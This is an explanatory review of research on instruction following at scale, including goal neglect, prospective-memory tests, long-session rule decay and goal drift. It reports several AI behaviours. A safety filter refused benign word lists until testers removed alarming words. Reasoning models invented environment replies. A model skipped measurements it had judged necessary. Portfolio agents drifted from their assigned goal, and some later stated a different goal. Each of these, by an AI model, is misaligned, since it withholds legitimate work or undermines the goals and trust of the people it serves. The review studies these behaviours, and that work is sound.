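The 2025 scores are out of date for the leading models, several of which could include all 500 words by May 2026. Arize, a company that sells monitoring tools for AI applications, reported this in *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions* (2026), a rerun of IFScale. Arize first repeated the original test on three of the old models and got similar curves, within 3 points on short lists and about 10 points at 500 words. It then enlarged the vocabulary to 10,000 words to find out where the new models would fail.

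GPT-5.5 included 99% of the words on lists of up to 5,000, apart from one dip at 4,000. DeepSeek V4 Pro began to miss words on lists of about 750 and left out nearly half of a list of 2,000. Claude Opus 4.7 included about half the words on a list of 5,000 when it answered. It often gave no answer because certain combinations of words set off a safety filter, so Arize had to remove alarming words from the vocabulary and retry many requests.

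Other failures at these lengths also had little to do with individual rules. On lists of more than 5,000 words, Gemini 3.1 Pro sometimes used up its output allowance on reasoning and produced little or no report. GPT-5.5 sometimes stopped partway and output a message stating that it could not fit 4,000 exact terms into a coherent report within the limits of the interface. This is not goal neglect in the psychologists' sense, because the message identifies the requirement and states that the model will not meet it. It is also much better for the user than a report that looks finished but is missing a thousand words, provided that someone reads far enough to find the message.

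The rerun made only 92 requests to GPT-5.5 and 56 to DeepSeek V4 Pro, so the points where the curves bend are approximate, but the improvement is too large to be noise. Arize concludes that developers can now put very long and detailed instructions in a single file, but concedes that the test measures only whether named items are included. This limits the conclusion considerably, because a required word can go almost anywhere in a report, and the model can stop attending to the rule once it has written the word. By contrast, "Never use a comma" applies to every sentence, and "run the tests before each commit" requires the agent to recognise the right moment.

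Models do much worse when the rules are more varied. In *Prompt Design at Scale*, Eliav (2026) had five models write an essay under 10 to 160 rules that a program could check. According to Kutomanov's summary, by 80 rules almost no reply from any model followed them all. Full compliance is a strict measure at that length, because a model has to keep each rule 99.1% of the time to keep all 80 in half of its replies. Still, a model that can include all 500 required words meets an even stricter standard. The two experiments used different models, so the kind of rule may not explain the whole difference, but a score on required words is clearly a poor guide to how a model will handle a mixed list.

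Eliav also compared putting the same block of rules in the system prompt with putting it in the user's message, ahead of the essay task. With 160 rules, moving them to the user's message raised compliance by 6.6 percentage points in Claude Haiku and 5.1 in a Qwen model labelled 35B. It lowered compliance by 8.7 points in Gemini Flash and 1.8 in another Qwen model, and made no clear difference in Claude Sonnet 5. In four of the five models, placement mattered more than the format of the list.

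Placement also changed how many rules a model could be given before its compliance began to drop sharply. Eliav estimated that point from a fitted curve. For Gemini Flash, it was about 82 rules in the system prompt but 46 in the user's message. For Claude Haiku, it was higher in the user's message, at 104 rules compared with 98 in the system prompt. A developer would have to test placement separately for each model.

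### How added rules make the task harder

The clash between the licence notice and the line limit points to a weakness in nearly all these experiments. Kutomanov argues that the number of rules is not a sound measure of load when all the rules apply to the same text. Each new rule narrows the range of replies that satisfy the others. Adding rules therefore gives the model more to keep track of and also makes the rules harder to satisfy together. One of Kutomanov's examples is the line limit in StyleMBPP, where the scores don't show how much of the drop comes from each effect.

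Leaving out contradictory rules, as Harada and colleagues did, doesn't solve this. A limit on length and a demand for several examples are compatible, but a reply that meets both is harder to write than one that meets either alone. Elder, Duesterwald and Muthusamy (2025), in *Boosting Instruction Following at Scale*, found that such tension was an important factor in the decline in performance on their benchmark of up to ten rules per prompt. They built a tool that scores the conflict within a set of rules, and the scores helped explain how performance changed.

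Improving replies after the model had written them raised the share of rules kept by up to 7 percentage points with two rules and up to 4 with ten. The model could therefore follow at least some of the rules it had broken, even with the others present. However, the gains are modest, and both explanations remain possible for the remaining failures.

IFScale has the same weakness in a less obvious form. A model could satisfy all 500 rules by printing the list of words, so the test discards such replies, along with reports that a judge model finds incoherent, and prompts the model again. The test is difficult because the model must fit hundreds of unrelated words into one sensible document, and each extra word makes this harder. The large gains of 2026 may therefore come as much from better or longer writing as from better tracking of instructions.

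Experimenters testing for goal neglect need evidence that the model can follow a rule in combination with the others, not just alone. Without that evidence, apparent neglect could be inability. A few successes by the same model on the same prompt would be enough, as would a successful revision of a failed reply.

### Rules that do not interfere

To avoid this problem, Kutomanov designed a test in which following one rule never affects what another requires. The model receives a list of replacements and a text of random nouns, in lines of ten, with no meaning to understand or preserve. It must copy the text and make every replacement on the list. For example, the rule "lake -> stone" means writing "stone" wherever the text has "lake". No word appears in two rules, and the replacement words never occur in the original text, so one rule can't trigger another. Every word is a single token, so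 the replacements are similar in difficulty. A program checks the model's word at each place where a rule applies.

Kutomanov tested GPT-4o mini, a small model that OpenAI released in July 2024, with 2,958 requests. Each request contained 1 to 256 rules and a text of 20 to 10,240 words, and together they produced 642,430 right-or-wrong verdicts. Kutomanov then used a statistical model to estimate how much each aspect of the task changed the log-odds of a correct replacement.

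Each doubling of the number of rules lowered the log-odds of success by about 0.43, multiplying the odds by 0.65. A model with odds of 99 to 1 (99% correct) would fall to about 64 to 1 (98.5%). The effect is small at that level, but extra rules in this task don't make the earlier ones harder to satisfy, so it is better evidence for a real load effect than a fall in IFScale. A rule's place in the list had a separate effect. The first eight rules did about equally well, while the odds of success for rules in places 65 to 128 were about a third of those for the first.

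The share of the text that needed changing mattered much more. With eight rules and a text made up of only eight different words, the model had to replace every word and got about half the replacements right. With eight rules and 64 different words, it got practically all of them right, although the text was longer. An agent's load may likewise depend on how often it has to act on its rules as well as on how many there are, though a word-replacement task is very different from an agent's work.

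In 995 of the requests, about a third, the model lost its place in the text. It skipped or merged lines or stopped before the end, and every replacement after that point counted as wrong. The number of rules made no difference to how often this happened in texts of the same length with the same share of replaced words. It was much more common in long texts and in texts where a larger share of the words needed replacing. So dense replacement probably appears to harm rule-following partly because the model loses its place, which is a copying failure rather than neglect of a rule.

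Kutomanov uses these estimates to calculate an "instruction capacity" of about 37 to 38 rules for GPT-4o mini at a success level of 95%, with a margin of roughly six rules either way. When every word in the text needs replacing, the capacity is 18 to 19. The calculation starts from the log-odds under the easiest conditions, 18.8, and subtracts the 5.0 needed for 95% success across texts of varying difficulty, which leaves a reserve of 13.8. Each added rule reduces this reserve, partly by lengthening the list and partly through its own place in it. The capacity is the number of rules that uses up the whole reserve, which is different from the length of list at which one replacement in twenty goes wrong.

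No single replacement incurs all those penalties. Applying the 37th rule incurs the penalty for a list of 37 and the penalty for being in 37th place, but not the penalties for all the earlier places. With Kutomanov's coefficients, that comes to about 2.8 of the 13.8, so under the easiest conditions the model should still score well above 95% with 37 rules. The figure of 37 could serve as an index for comparing models on the same test, but it is not a sound limit on the length of a system prompt.

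So far there is also nothing to compare Kutomanov's measurement with. GPT-4o mini was two years old and far behind the leading models when Kutomanov measured it, and he warns that larger models may behave in qualitatively different ways. The measurement would have cost about $6 at list prices. Kutomanov estimates that a full measurement of a leading model of October 2026, such as Claude Fable 5.1 or GPT-6 Astra, would cost about $9,500.

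An experimenter could use the same materials for a much smaller experiment with idle rules, like those in the human research. Every rule in Kutomanov's lists applies to some word in the text, but the experimenter could add rules for words that never occur. If the model then made more mistakes with the rules that do apply, neither conflict between rules nor a harder task could explain the increase.

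## The same requirement beside a harder task

Two experiments kept one requirement fixed and added other work, which raised the task load but left the instruction load almost unchanged. Mittal paired a single formatting rule with quiz questions, arithmetic or an article to summarise. In *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025) had models measure blocks, first as the whole task and then as one step in building a tower. Models did worse on the fixed part in both experiments, but not all of the decline was neglect.

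### Prospective memory

Mittal's psychological model is prospective memory, the ability to carry out an intended action later, such as returning a book to the library. *The influence of negative affective states on the neurophysiological correlates* describes the usual laboratory test. People work continuously on an "ongoing task", such as deciding whether each item matches the one shown two places earlier. They must also remember to press a key when a particular word, the "cue", appears.

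People are more likely to miss the cue when the ongoing task is demanding. *How important is importance for prospective memory?*, a review, gives the example of forgetting to buy groceries on the drive home, which is more likely in rush-hour traffic than on an empty road. The kind of cue also matters. *Prospective Memory and Regional Functional Connectivity in Subcortical Ischemic Vascular Disease* explains that some cues lie where the ongoing task already directs a person's attention and tend to bring the intention to mind spontaneously, while others require the person to keep watching for them.

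Prospective memory can fail because people forget what they meant to do, even when the failure looks like goal neglect, as forgetting the groceries does. *Loads and loads and loads* (Meier and Zimmermann, 2015) varied the number of cues, the complexity of the intended action and the difficulty of the ongoing task. A harder ongoing task affected how well people remembered the intended action. This is forgetting rather than goal neglect, and it has no obvious counterpart in a model whose prompt still contains the instruction.

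### One formatting rule and a second request

Mittal took 90 prompts from IFEval, six for each of 15 types of rule, and appended a second request to each, introduced by "Additionally, please also complete the following". The second request was a trivia question, a multiple-choice question, one, three or five arithmetic word problems, or a news article to summarise. Mittal tested three models: o4-mini (a small reasoning model from OpenAI), DeepSeek-V3.1 and Llama-3.3-70B. The study used more than 8,000 prompts in total. The table shows the share of replies that followed the rule.

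| Work added to the original prompt | o4-mini | DeepSeek-V3.1 | Llama-3.3-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.1% | 89.3% | 88.9% |
| Trivia question | 82.2% | 83.0% | 87.8% |
| Multiple-choice question | 82.0% | 77.4% | 86.2% |
| One arithmetic problem | 83.6% | 78.5% | 81.9% |
| Three arithmetic problems | 71.1% | 84.4% | 84.4% |
| Five arithmetic problems | 66.7% | 72.2% | 70.4% |
| Article to summarise | 77.5% | 78.9% | 86.8% |

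Every kind of added work lowered compliance in every model. Mittal's abstract reports drops of 2% to 21%, while the detailed results range from 1.1 to 19.5 percentage points. DeepSeek-V3.1 lost 10.2 points on average, o4-mini 8.9 and Llama 6.0. DeepSeek's drop was statistically significant for trivia, multiple choice, a single arithmetic problem and summarising. For o4-mini, only the drops with three arithmetic problems and with an article were significant. Mittal did not correct for making 18 comparisons.

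Compliance did not fall steadily as the work got harder. Mittal ranks arithmetic as a heavier load than trivia, yet o4-mini followed the rule slightly more often alongside one arithmetic problem than alongside a trivia question. DeepSeek and Llama did better with three problems than with one, then worse with five. Small samples may explain part of this. The reported percentages are consistent with 270 replies per model with one problem, 90 with three and 54 with five. The smaller sets may also have contained a different mix of easy and hard rules. For o4-mini with five problems, the 95% confidence interval runs from 54% to 80%.

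Adding five arithmetic problems also adds five requests instead of making a single task harder, and it lengthens both the prompt and the reply. Replies averaged 1,150 tokens with five problems and 538 with nothing added. Mittal capped output at 2,048 tokens, a limit that for o4-mini also covers the reasoning that users don't see. A reply cut off by the cap can't end with a required phrase, however well the model was tracking the rule. To isolate difficulty, an experimenter would have to compare easy and hard problems that need answers of about the same length.

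### Which rules suffered

Mittal broke the results down by type of rule for prompts with one added arithmetic problem. Compliance with a rule to end on an exact phrase fell by 50 points in DeepSeek and 17 in each of the other two models. Compliance with a rule to reply in JSON, a structured data format, fell by 50 points in Llama and 17 in DeepSeek but did not fall in o4-mini. For the rule on the number of bullet points, the drop was 44 points in DeepSeek and 11 or 12 in the others. Compliance with prohibitions fell much less. No model did worse at avoiding forbidden words, and only DeepSeek did worse at avoiding commas, by 11 points. With six prompts per type, though, a 50-point drop means three more failed prompts.

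Mittal explains the pattern by when each rule applies. A ban on commas is relevant to every token the model writes, whereas a closing phrase must be written hundreds of tokens after the instruction. This explanation fits the closing phrase but not much else. The rule on capital letters also applies to every word, yet it lost between 17 and 22 points in all three models. JSON and bullet points affect the body of the reply as much as its end. In a later part of the same study, DeepSeek added a required postscript every time, although that also comes last. A model can often avoid forbidden words without trying, because the answer to an arithmetic problem rarely needs them.

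### Whether the rule covers the second answer

One of Mittal's prompts asks for a strange rap song about Alexander the Great that must finish with "Peace!", and says no words may follow. The prompt then asks for a summary of a news article. o4-mini ended its song with "Peace!" and then wrote the summary, so the program marked the rule as broken because text came after the phrase. The model could have passed by putting the summary first, but the instruction was about finishing the song, and most readers would probably accept its response.

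Another prompt asks for exactly three names for a black and white dog, as bullet points, and then gives a problem about balloons. o4-mini listed Oreo, Panda and Domino, then worked through the balloon problem in a four-line list. The program counted seven bullet points and failed the reply.

Other failures are much clearer. DeepSeek was told "Do not use commas in your response". It rewrote a sentence without any, then used two in its arithmetic. "Response" covers both parts, so this looks more like neglect, though habit may have contributed, since people usually write out arithmetic with commas.

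Mittal inspected 187 replies in which the model did the added task correctly but broke a rule it had followed with the original prompt. In 44 of them, the required ending appeared partway through and the reply continued. In another 125, by Mittal's description, the model applied the rule to only part of its output. So in about nine out of ten of these failures, the model followed the rule somewhere in the reply and had not lost the instruction. It may have read the rule as belonging to the first request, or stopped applying it when it moved on to the second.

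The wording of each prompt would help separate these cases, but Mittal does not sort the failures by wording. Ending each rule with a sentence stating that the rule covers the whole reply, including the answer to the second request, would settle the question. Participants in the letter-monitoring experiments gained this kind of clarity through practice.

### What the reminder changed

Mittal also tried a prompt that made the rule more prominent. It opened with the heading "IMPORTANT FORMATTING INSTRUCTION" and the rule, then gave the trivia question, arithmetic or article. It closed with "Remember to follow ALL of my formatting instructions above". Compliance rose to between 90% and 100% for every model and every kind of task. With five arithmetic problems, DeepSeek's compliance rose from 72.2% to 100%.

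Mittal attributes the recovery to the rule's prominence, but the new prompt also dropped the original writing task, so the model only had to answer the question in the required format and not write the rap song or the article. Replies to trivia prompts averaged 248 tokens, compared with 558 with the writing task. Removing that task lightened the load and, by leaving only one request, made it clear what the rule covered. These changes could also explain why compliance often exceeded the 86% to 89% seen on the original prompts, which included the writing but no added task.

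A second experiment in the study tests the reminder better because Mittal kept the writing task throughout and switched only the closing reminder on or off. Each prompt asked for a short text on a neutral topic, such as the history of bridges, under one, two, three or five rules, with up to three arithmetic problems. The reminder raised full compliance by an average of 5.8 points in o4-mini, 2.5 in Llama and 1.7 in DeepSeek, compared with 17.7, 12.7 and 16.9 points in the first experiment.

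The effect also varied widely between combinations. With three rules and three problems, the reminder raised o4-mini's full compliance from 50% to 74%. With two rules and three problems, compliance fell from 95% to 75%. Mittal used only ten prompts per combination and a single run, so a few replies could produce swings of this size. A generic one-sentence reminder may still help, but the study gives no good reason to expect it to restore compliance to nearly 100%.

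### Several rules beside arithmetic

The same experiment shows how task load and instruction load combine. The table gives full compliance, averaged over prompts with and without the reminder.

| Rules in the prompt | o4-mini, no problems | o4-mini, three problems | DeepSeek, no problems | DeepSeek, three problems | Llama, no problems | Llama, three problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 97% | 100% | 85% | 100% | 100% |
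| 2 | 95% | 85% | 85% | 70% | 100% | 85% |
| 3 | 97% | 62% | 100% | 70% | 95% | 85% |
| 5 | 55% | 33% | 65% | 65% | 95% | 75% |

Adding arithmetic did little to lower compliance when there was only one rule, except in DeepSeek. With five rules, it lowered o4-mini's score by 22.5 points and Llama's by 20. Some of that drop comes from failures compounding across the five rules. If failures were independent, the five-rule scores would imply that o4-mini followed each rule about 89% of the time without arithmetic and 80% with three problems, and Llama 99% and 94%. Per-rule compliance therefore seems to fall, but by less than half as much as the scores in the table.

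Some of the rules also interfered with each other. In separate prompts, Mittal paired a word limit with an exact number of bullet points. Full compliance was 15 to 22 points lower than for random pairs of rules.

### The fall in arithmetic accuracy

Following the rule might also make the model worse at the task. Mittal reports that o4-mini's arithmetic accuracy dropped from 93% on one problem without a formatting rule to 27% on three problems with one. The study has no score for three problems without a rule, so the rule's effect on three problems is unknown.

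In the like-for-like comparison, which uses the same problem in both conditions, o4-mini fell from 93.3% to 85.9%, Llama from 94.4% to 83.3%, and DeepSeek from 87.8% to 84.4%. Accuracy fell by 6 to 10 points on multiple choice and barely changed on trivia.

o4-mini's 27% with three problems is suspect, because it scored 54% with five, and a heavier load can't explain a higher score. The marking program takes the last number in a reply as the model's answer, so a number in a postscript or closing remark could make a correct solution count as wrong.

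After all these corrections, Mittal's study still shows that a second request makes models apply a rule less consistently across a reply. Some failures, such as the commas in the arithmetic, are unmistakable. The study does not show how large the effect would be if every rule stated its scope, or whether harder work causes more inconsistency than easier work of the same length. Mittal suggests that representations of the task crowd out the formatting rule inside the model, but did not examine the models' internal activity.

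### Postponed tasks in a simulated week

*PM-Bench* (Liu and Gabriel, 2026) tests prospective memory with a set-up closer to the human one. An agent goes through a simulated week of 80 steps. At each step it chooses an everyday activity, such as pouring coffee or toasting bread, and decides whether any postponed task is due. These tasks include taking asthma medication at 21:00 and booking an appointment once a slot opens. The F1 score runs from 0 to 100 and penalises both missed actions and actions at the wrong moment.

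Eight models averaged 60.0 without any aids. GPT-5.3-Codex did best, at 78.9. Letting each agent keep a running list of its pending tasks raised the average to 62.8. Automatic prompts to check the clock, email and other sources lowered it to 57.8 when they came every 30 simulated minutes. With these prompts, the eight models carried out tasks that were not due 489 times, compared with 199. Letting the agent switch the prompts on or off gave the best average, 65.1. More reminders can therefore make an agent act too readily, an error that Mittal's test could not detect because a formatting rule is always in force.

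Some misses in this benchmark aren't neglect, because some cues appear only if the agent checks a source such as its email, and an agent that never looks can't know that it is time to act. The everyday activities stay easy throughout, so the benchmark doesn't test whether harder work would cause more misses. *Prospective Memory for Proactive LLM Agents* (2026) proposes a memory system that separates recognising the right moment from carrying out the action. The system outperformed existing memory systems on delayed tasks while limiting unnecessary interventions.

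### Measuring as a whole task and as a step

Everitt and colleagues dealt with ability more carefully than Mittal did. Their agents worked in a text-only world with three to five blocks, each 5 to 10 cm tall. Each reading of a block's height contained a random error with a standard deviation of 10% of that height. One reading of an 8 cm block is typically off by about 0.8 cm, and the average of four readings by about 0.4 cm. The researchers explained in the instructions that repeated readings help and that agents could take as many as they liked.

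In the simplest task, the agent only had to estimate the height of one block. In one larger task it had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, and in another it had to divide all the blocks into two towers of roughly equal height. The researchers tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and ran each task 30 times for each number of blocks.

All eight models took fewer measurements per block when measuring was a step in a larger task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once and wrote that it should probably take multiple measurements, but then added, "However, for now, I'll proceed". It built a poor pair of towers from those readings.

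A lower count isn't always a fault. In another run, the same model had to build the tallest tower from two of four blocks. It measured all four once, saw that two were probably taller, and measured only those two three more times each. It found the best tower with ten readings, and extra readings of the two shorter blocks would have been wasted.

The comparison of counts has another weakness. Weaker models sometimes got stuck repeating the same action when measuring was their only task, which inflated the average for that condition. For this reason, Everitt and colleagues used the median to rank the models on the measuring task, but they compared the two conditions using averages.

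### The goal-directedness measure

The main measure avoids these problems by scoring the towers instead of counting readings. Everitt and colleagues define *goal-directedness* as a model's propensity to use its available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal. They calculate it as

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of ability − random result)

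A score of 1 means the model did as well as its abilities allow, and 0 means it did no better than chance. Suppose random choices gave towers averaging 15 cm and full use of the model's ability gave 18 cm. If the model's towers averaged 17 cm, its score would be 2/3.

The difficult part is estimating what the model could have achieved. For the two-block tower, the researchers simulated it in four steps:

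1. Take the true block heights from one of the model's runs.
2. Add to each height an error drawn at random from the model's own results on the measuring task.
3. Choose the two blocks that now appear tallest.
4. Record the true height of a tower made from those two.

The researchers repeated this 10,000 times and averaged the results. A model that measures badly even when measuring is its only task gets a lower target, so poor ability does not count against it. For the more complex tasks, they also tested separately how well each model could think of possible arrangements, calculate their heights, choose the best one and build it.

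Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 1.5 Pro came closest to full goal-directedness. The paper presents its scores in charts, and a contributor to the forum thread *GDM paper* put Gemini 2.0 and Claude 3.7 above 95% and GPT-4 above 70%. On the tasks that involved measuring, most of the other models fell short of full goal-directedness, but Everitt and colleagues could not be sure that the two leading models did.

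A longer context does not fully explain the shortfall. In another test with the Gemini models, the researchers asked for the height of one block, then the next, and then for the tower, all in one continuous context. The models generally built better towers this way than when they received the whole task at once, although the context was at least as long. Gemini 1.5 Flash was an exception in some conditions. People made a similar gain when Duncan and colleagues divided up puzzles for them.

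Encouragement had a smaller effect. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its towers, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse, especially with five blocks. Even with encouragement, it still performed well below the level the simulation predicted if it fully used its ability.

### Whether too few measurements count as neglect

The block experiment meets one criterion for goal neglect better than Mittal's does, because the researchers measured what each model could do alone and built that into the score. It meets another less well, because the prompt mentioned that the agent could measure a block more than once but no instruction required it. An agent that stopped after one reading made less effort towards the goal but broke no rule. Gemini 1.5 Pro's comment about taking more measurements also suggests a choice, since the model mentioned the option but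 did not take it.

Everitt and colleagues note that developers may have trained their models to keep outputs short and finish promptly, which conflicts with measuring every block many times. If so, stopping early would be a default behaviour that the larger task brings out. Adding a rule such as "measure every block at least three times" would make the experiment a direct test of neglect.

The results are also old, from models run in March and April 2025. The researchers left out reasoning models, which often made up the environment's replies instead of waiting for them. The forum contributor argued that the tasks are too easy to show whether later models are more goal-directed, since the best scores were already above 95%. The method also requires tasks that split cleanly into parts whose results predict the result of the whole, which rules out much of what agents do.

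No one appears to have repeated the block experiment with newer models. The closest later work, *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), follows an agent through a grid towards a target square and examines the model's internal activity as well as its moves. The researchers could recover a rough map of where the agent and its target were from that activity. When the model reasoned before moving, the internal information shifted from the map towards the next move. A similar analysis of Mittal's prompts could test the idea that the task crowds out the rule, by checking whether information about the rule fades when the model turns to the second request.

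## An instruction given early in a long session

An agent usually reads its rules at the start of a session and has to apply them much later, after files, tool output and its own replies have accumulated. This text can grow while the number of rules and the difficulty of each step stay the same. Anchan and Sen isolated its effect in their experiment with the missing answer line by varying only the amount of text between an instruction and the problem it applied to.

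### Padding between the instruction and the problem

The model was gpt-oss-20b, a small open-weight model from OpenAI, run at low reasoning effort. The researchers generated 100 word problems, each a chain of six arithmetic operations. The system prompt contained the instruction about the answer line, and the padding that followed it was ordinary prose without digits, presented as material from earlier in the session. The model tried the same 100 problems twice at each of five context lengths, so the differences between the table's rows are not due to problem difficulty.

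| Context length (tokens) | Wrong number | Answer line missing | Either fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| 107 | 5.5% | 0% | 5.5% |
| 2,117 | 5.0% | 0.5% | 5.5% |
| 8,023 | 5.5% | 5.0% | 10.0% |
| 31,641 | 3.5% | 6.5% | 10.0% |
| 63,129 | 6.0% | 25.5% | 29.5% |

Compared with the same problems at the other four lengths, the longest context raised the rate of wrong numbers by 1.1 percentage points (standard error 1.9), so it may have had no effect on the arithmetic. It raised the rate of missing answer lines by 22.5 points (standard error 3.4). Someone who checked only the numbers would conclude that the padding did no harm, but a program that looks for the answer line would find none in a quarter of the replies.

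Neither inability nor a lost instruction explains the missing lines well, but habit is harder to rule out. Anchan and Sen did not run the problems without the instruction, so the model's default way of ending a solution is unknown, and a lapse into it would look the same as neglect.

At the longest length, the omissions were spread almost at random across the problems. The model left out the line in both attempts at 9 problems, in one attempt at 33 and in neither attempt at 58. If each reply independently had a 25.5% chance of lacking the line, the expected numbers would be about 7, 38 and 55. Each reply came from a fresh run with a single chance to follow the instruction, so the pilot can't show whether a model that lapses once in a session keeps lapsing, as people usually do.

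It also can't show how a stronger model, or the same model with more reasoning, would do. A model that restates its instructions before answering, as DeepSeek-R1 did in one of Harada and colleagues' examples, might recover the format instruction however far back it is. The padding was irrelevant to the problems, whereas most of what an agent accumulates is relevant to its task. In the same paper's ledger experiment, where each step added to a series of transactions, errors in the work itself rose steeply with context length. The researchers stored only the last 200 characters of each reply, so they could not check whether any reply had reached the 1,024-token limit, although the stored endings show no obvious sign of it.

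In this design, the distance between the instruction and the problem grew with the length of the context. Repeating the instruction beside the problem, with the padding unchanged, would separate their effects. Anchan and Sen predict that this would restore most of the answer lines, but they did not test it.

### Rules that must hold for fifty turns

In a conversation, the model's own earlier replies come between the rule and the current request, whereas the pilot had only padding there. Early tests used short conversations. *Multi-IF* (He, Jin and colleagues, 2024) extended prompts from IFEval into conversations in eight languages, each with three turns consisting of a user message and the model's reply. The accuracy of o1-preview, a reasoning model of that year, fell from 87.7% in the first turn to 70.7% in the third. *MMMT-IF* (2024) scattered instructions through longer chats that included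 images. People who wrote reference answers for it followed 94% of the instructions on average, so the task itself was not especially hard.

*SEQUOR* (Canaverde, Alves and colleagues, 2026) tested models in conversations of up to 50 turns. It simulated 200 people who each ask an assistant 50 everyday questions, and combined the questions with rules about form and style that users had set in real conversations. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, a small commercial model from Google, did better than the ten open-weight models tested. The table shows how far the rate of full compliance fell between the first turn and the last.

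| How the rules arrive | Average fall, all models | Fall in Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite |
|---|---|---|
| One rule in the first turn | 26% | up to 12% |
| Three rules in the first turn | 38% | 25% |
| One rule in the first turn, two more later | 63% | 40% |
| Rules added or replaced at random | 27% | 9% |

Compounding is enough to explain the steeper fall with three rules, so it does not mean that the rules interfered with each other. If the chance of following one rule drops by 26%, to 0.74 of its starting value, the chance of following all three of a set of independent rules drops to 0.74³, or about 0.41. That is a fall of 59%, more than the 38% observed.

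The 63% is harder to interpret because the conversations in that row begin with one rule and end with three. Part of the fall comes from having more rules to follow, and part may come from marking errors. GPT-oss-120B judged whether each reply followed each rule. When the researchers tested it on answers written to follow or break a rule, it was wrong 6.1% of the time overall, failing 11.5% of the answers written to comply and passing 0.7% of those written to break the rule. At that rate, a model that never broke a rule would score about 88% with one rule and 69% if it had to pass all three. The real effect is probably smaller, because the researchers checked only some of the test answers by hand, and some that the judge failed may really have broken the rule.

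Neither problem affects a comparison between conversations with three rules in force. In that comparison, models did worse when the rules arrived one at a time than when all three were there from the start. This is surprising if distance weakens a rule, because two of the three rules were more recent when they arrived one at a time. Canaverde and colleagues suggest that models have trouble retaining the earlier rules or working out how the rules fit together. A model might also treat a new rule as replacing the old one, or imitate its own earlier replies, which came before the new rule.

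In another version of the test, a new rule replaced the old one every five or ten turns. Average accuracy returned to its first-turn level each time, even at turn 41, so a long conversation evidently didn't prevent models from following a new rule. Accuracy then declined again over later turns, often faster than after the first rule. The decline seems to depend on what happens after the user gives a rule, and the total length of the conversation is a poor guide to that.

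Some of the decline in the longest conversations may be due to truncation rather than neglect. When a conversation outgrew a model's context window, the test program kept only the most recent part, so a rule from the first turn could be lost, as it can be when a summary omits it. Truncation cannot explain the decline when rules changed at random, because every rule then in force dated from the last 15 turns. It is also unlikely to explain the repeated declines between replacements.

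A more serious alternative explanation is that models gradually return to their default behavior. To build their pool of 1,446 rules, Canaverde and colleagues had four small models answer questions without any rule and kept only rules that at least 70% of those answers broke, such as a ban on pronouns. Nearly every rule in the test therefore opposes what a model does by default, so a return to that behavior could explain the decline. Testing rules that the default neither favors nor opposes, such as which of two equally common date formats to use, would help separate this explanation from neglect.

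Stronger models seem better at keeping to a single rule. In *When LLMs Forget What They Believe*, Zhu and Yuan (2026) gave seven models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, one rule to follow throughout each conversation. They counted a reply as successful only if it followed the rule and answered the user's latest question. The average success rate was 90.9% at turn 3 and 90.0% at turn 12. Gemini 3.1 Pro was far below the rest and fell from 64% to 54%. The other six also took a longer test with rules about numbers, formats and conditions, and followed them in 94.4% of replies at turn 12, 95.8% at turn 30 and 90.3% at turn 50. The drop from turn 12 to turn 50 was three replies out of 72.

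The two studies used different rules and different marking, so the choice of models may not fully explain why their results differ. Still, most of the models in SEQUOR were much smaller, and its best model also declined least with a single rule, so the average fall of 26% is a poor guide to how much a leading model would decline. These tests also don't cover rules about what an agent does, such as running a test suite, which are common in coding sessions.

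Whether a rule prohibits or requires something may also matter. *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (Gamage, 2026) found that prohibitions weakened as context accumulated while requirements mostly held. This difference appeared in three of the four models with results for individual rules, and came mainly from a ban on bullet points. In the padded-context pilot, the model broke a requirement, but it had no earlier replies of its own with an answer line to copy.

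### When another goal takes over

An agent can also stop following its first instruction because its aim has changed. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, define *goal drift* as an agent's tendency to deviate from its original goal over time. Drift and neglect can both lead an agent to break the same instruction, but a drifting agent is pursuing something else and may no longer state the original goal when asked.

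Their agents managed the share portfolio of a fictional investment firm. The system prompt set a goal, such as minimising the carbon emissions of the companies in the portfolio, and the available shares forced a choice between low emissions and high profits. As the simulation went on, the agents received news articles and emails that favoured the other goal, such as an email from a pension fund saying it needed better returns. None of these messages directly told the agents to change their goal.

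The researchers scored drift by comparing each run with a baseline run without that pressure. If an agent put 80% of its budget into suitable shares in the baseline and 60% under pressure, its score was 0.2. With a plain statement of the goal, the four models' drift scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 when the goal was profit and from 0.25 to 0.37 when it was low emissions. Telling the agent that this was its "one and only goal" and to ignore the alternative completely reduced drift in every model.

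In a harder version, the agent's instructions were to pursue profit first, as a temporary step, and return to low emissions once the fund reached a certain size. The longer the first phase lasted, the more the agents drifted afterwards. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 steps. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best of the four, never bought the wrong shares in 240 runs, some with a first phase of more than 90,000 tokens.

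Agents had more trouble selling than buying. The prompt told them to sell their high-emission shares in the second phase. Claude 3.5 Haiku bought almost entirely the right shares in that phase, but the longer the first phase had been, the more of the old shares it kept. This is closer to goal neglect than the rest of the experiment is, because Haiku evidently followed the new goal when buying but did not meet an explicit requirement that followed from it. Keeping shares also requires no action, so an agent could make this error by doing nothing.

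In other runs the agent had clearly changed its goal. Arike and colleagues asked each agent what its goal was at the end of the simulations that combined the temporary goal with outside pressure. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never gave a conflicting goal, but GPT-4o mini did in a large majority of runs, and models that drifted more also gave conflicting goals more often. This suggests something other than neglect in GPT-4o mini, although it may have been describing its recent purchases rather than what had guided them.

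### Distance and imitation

Arike and colleagues tested whether drift came from the distance between the system prompt and the later decisions by replacing the first phase with one repeated token, keeping the length the same. Drift was much lower in nearly every case and grew only slightly with length. They then kept the user's messages from the first phase but replaced the agent's replies and tool calls with meaningless strings. An agent that imitated this history could not trade at all. Drift scores rose with the number of meaningless replies and tended to be higher in the models that had drifted most in the original experiment.

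The researchers conclude that agents drift mainly because they continue the pattern of behaviour in their context. They call the evidence suggestive because most of the supporting correlations were not statistically significant. The conclusion does fit the conversations in which a newly added rule conflicts with earlier replies.

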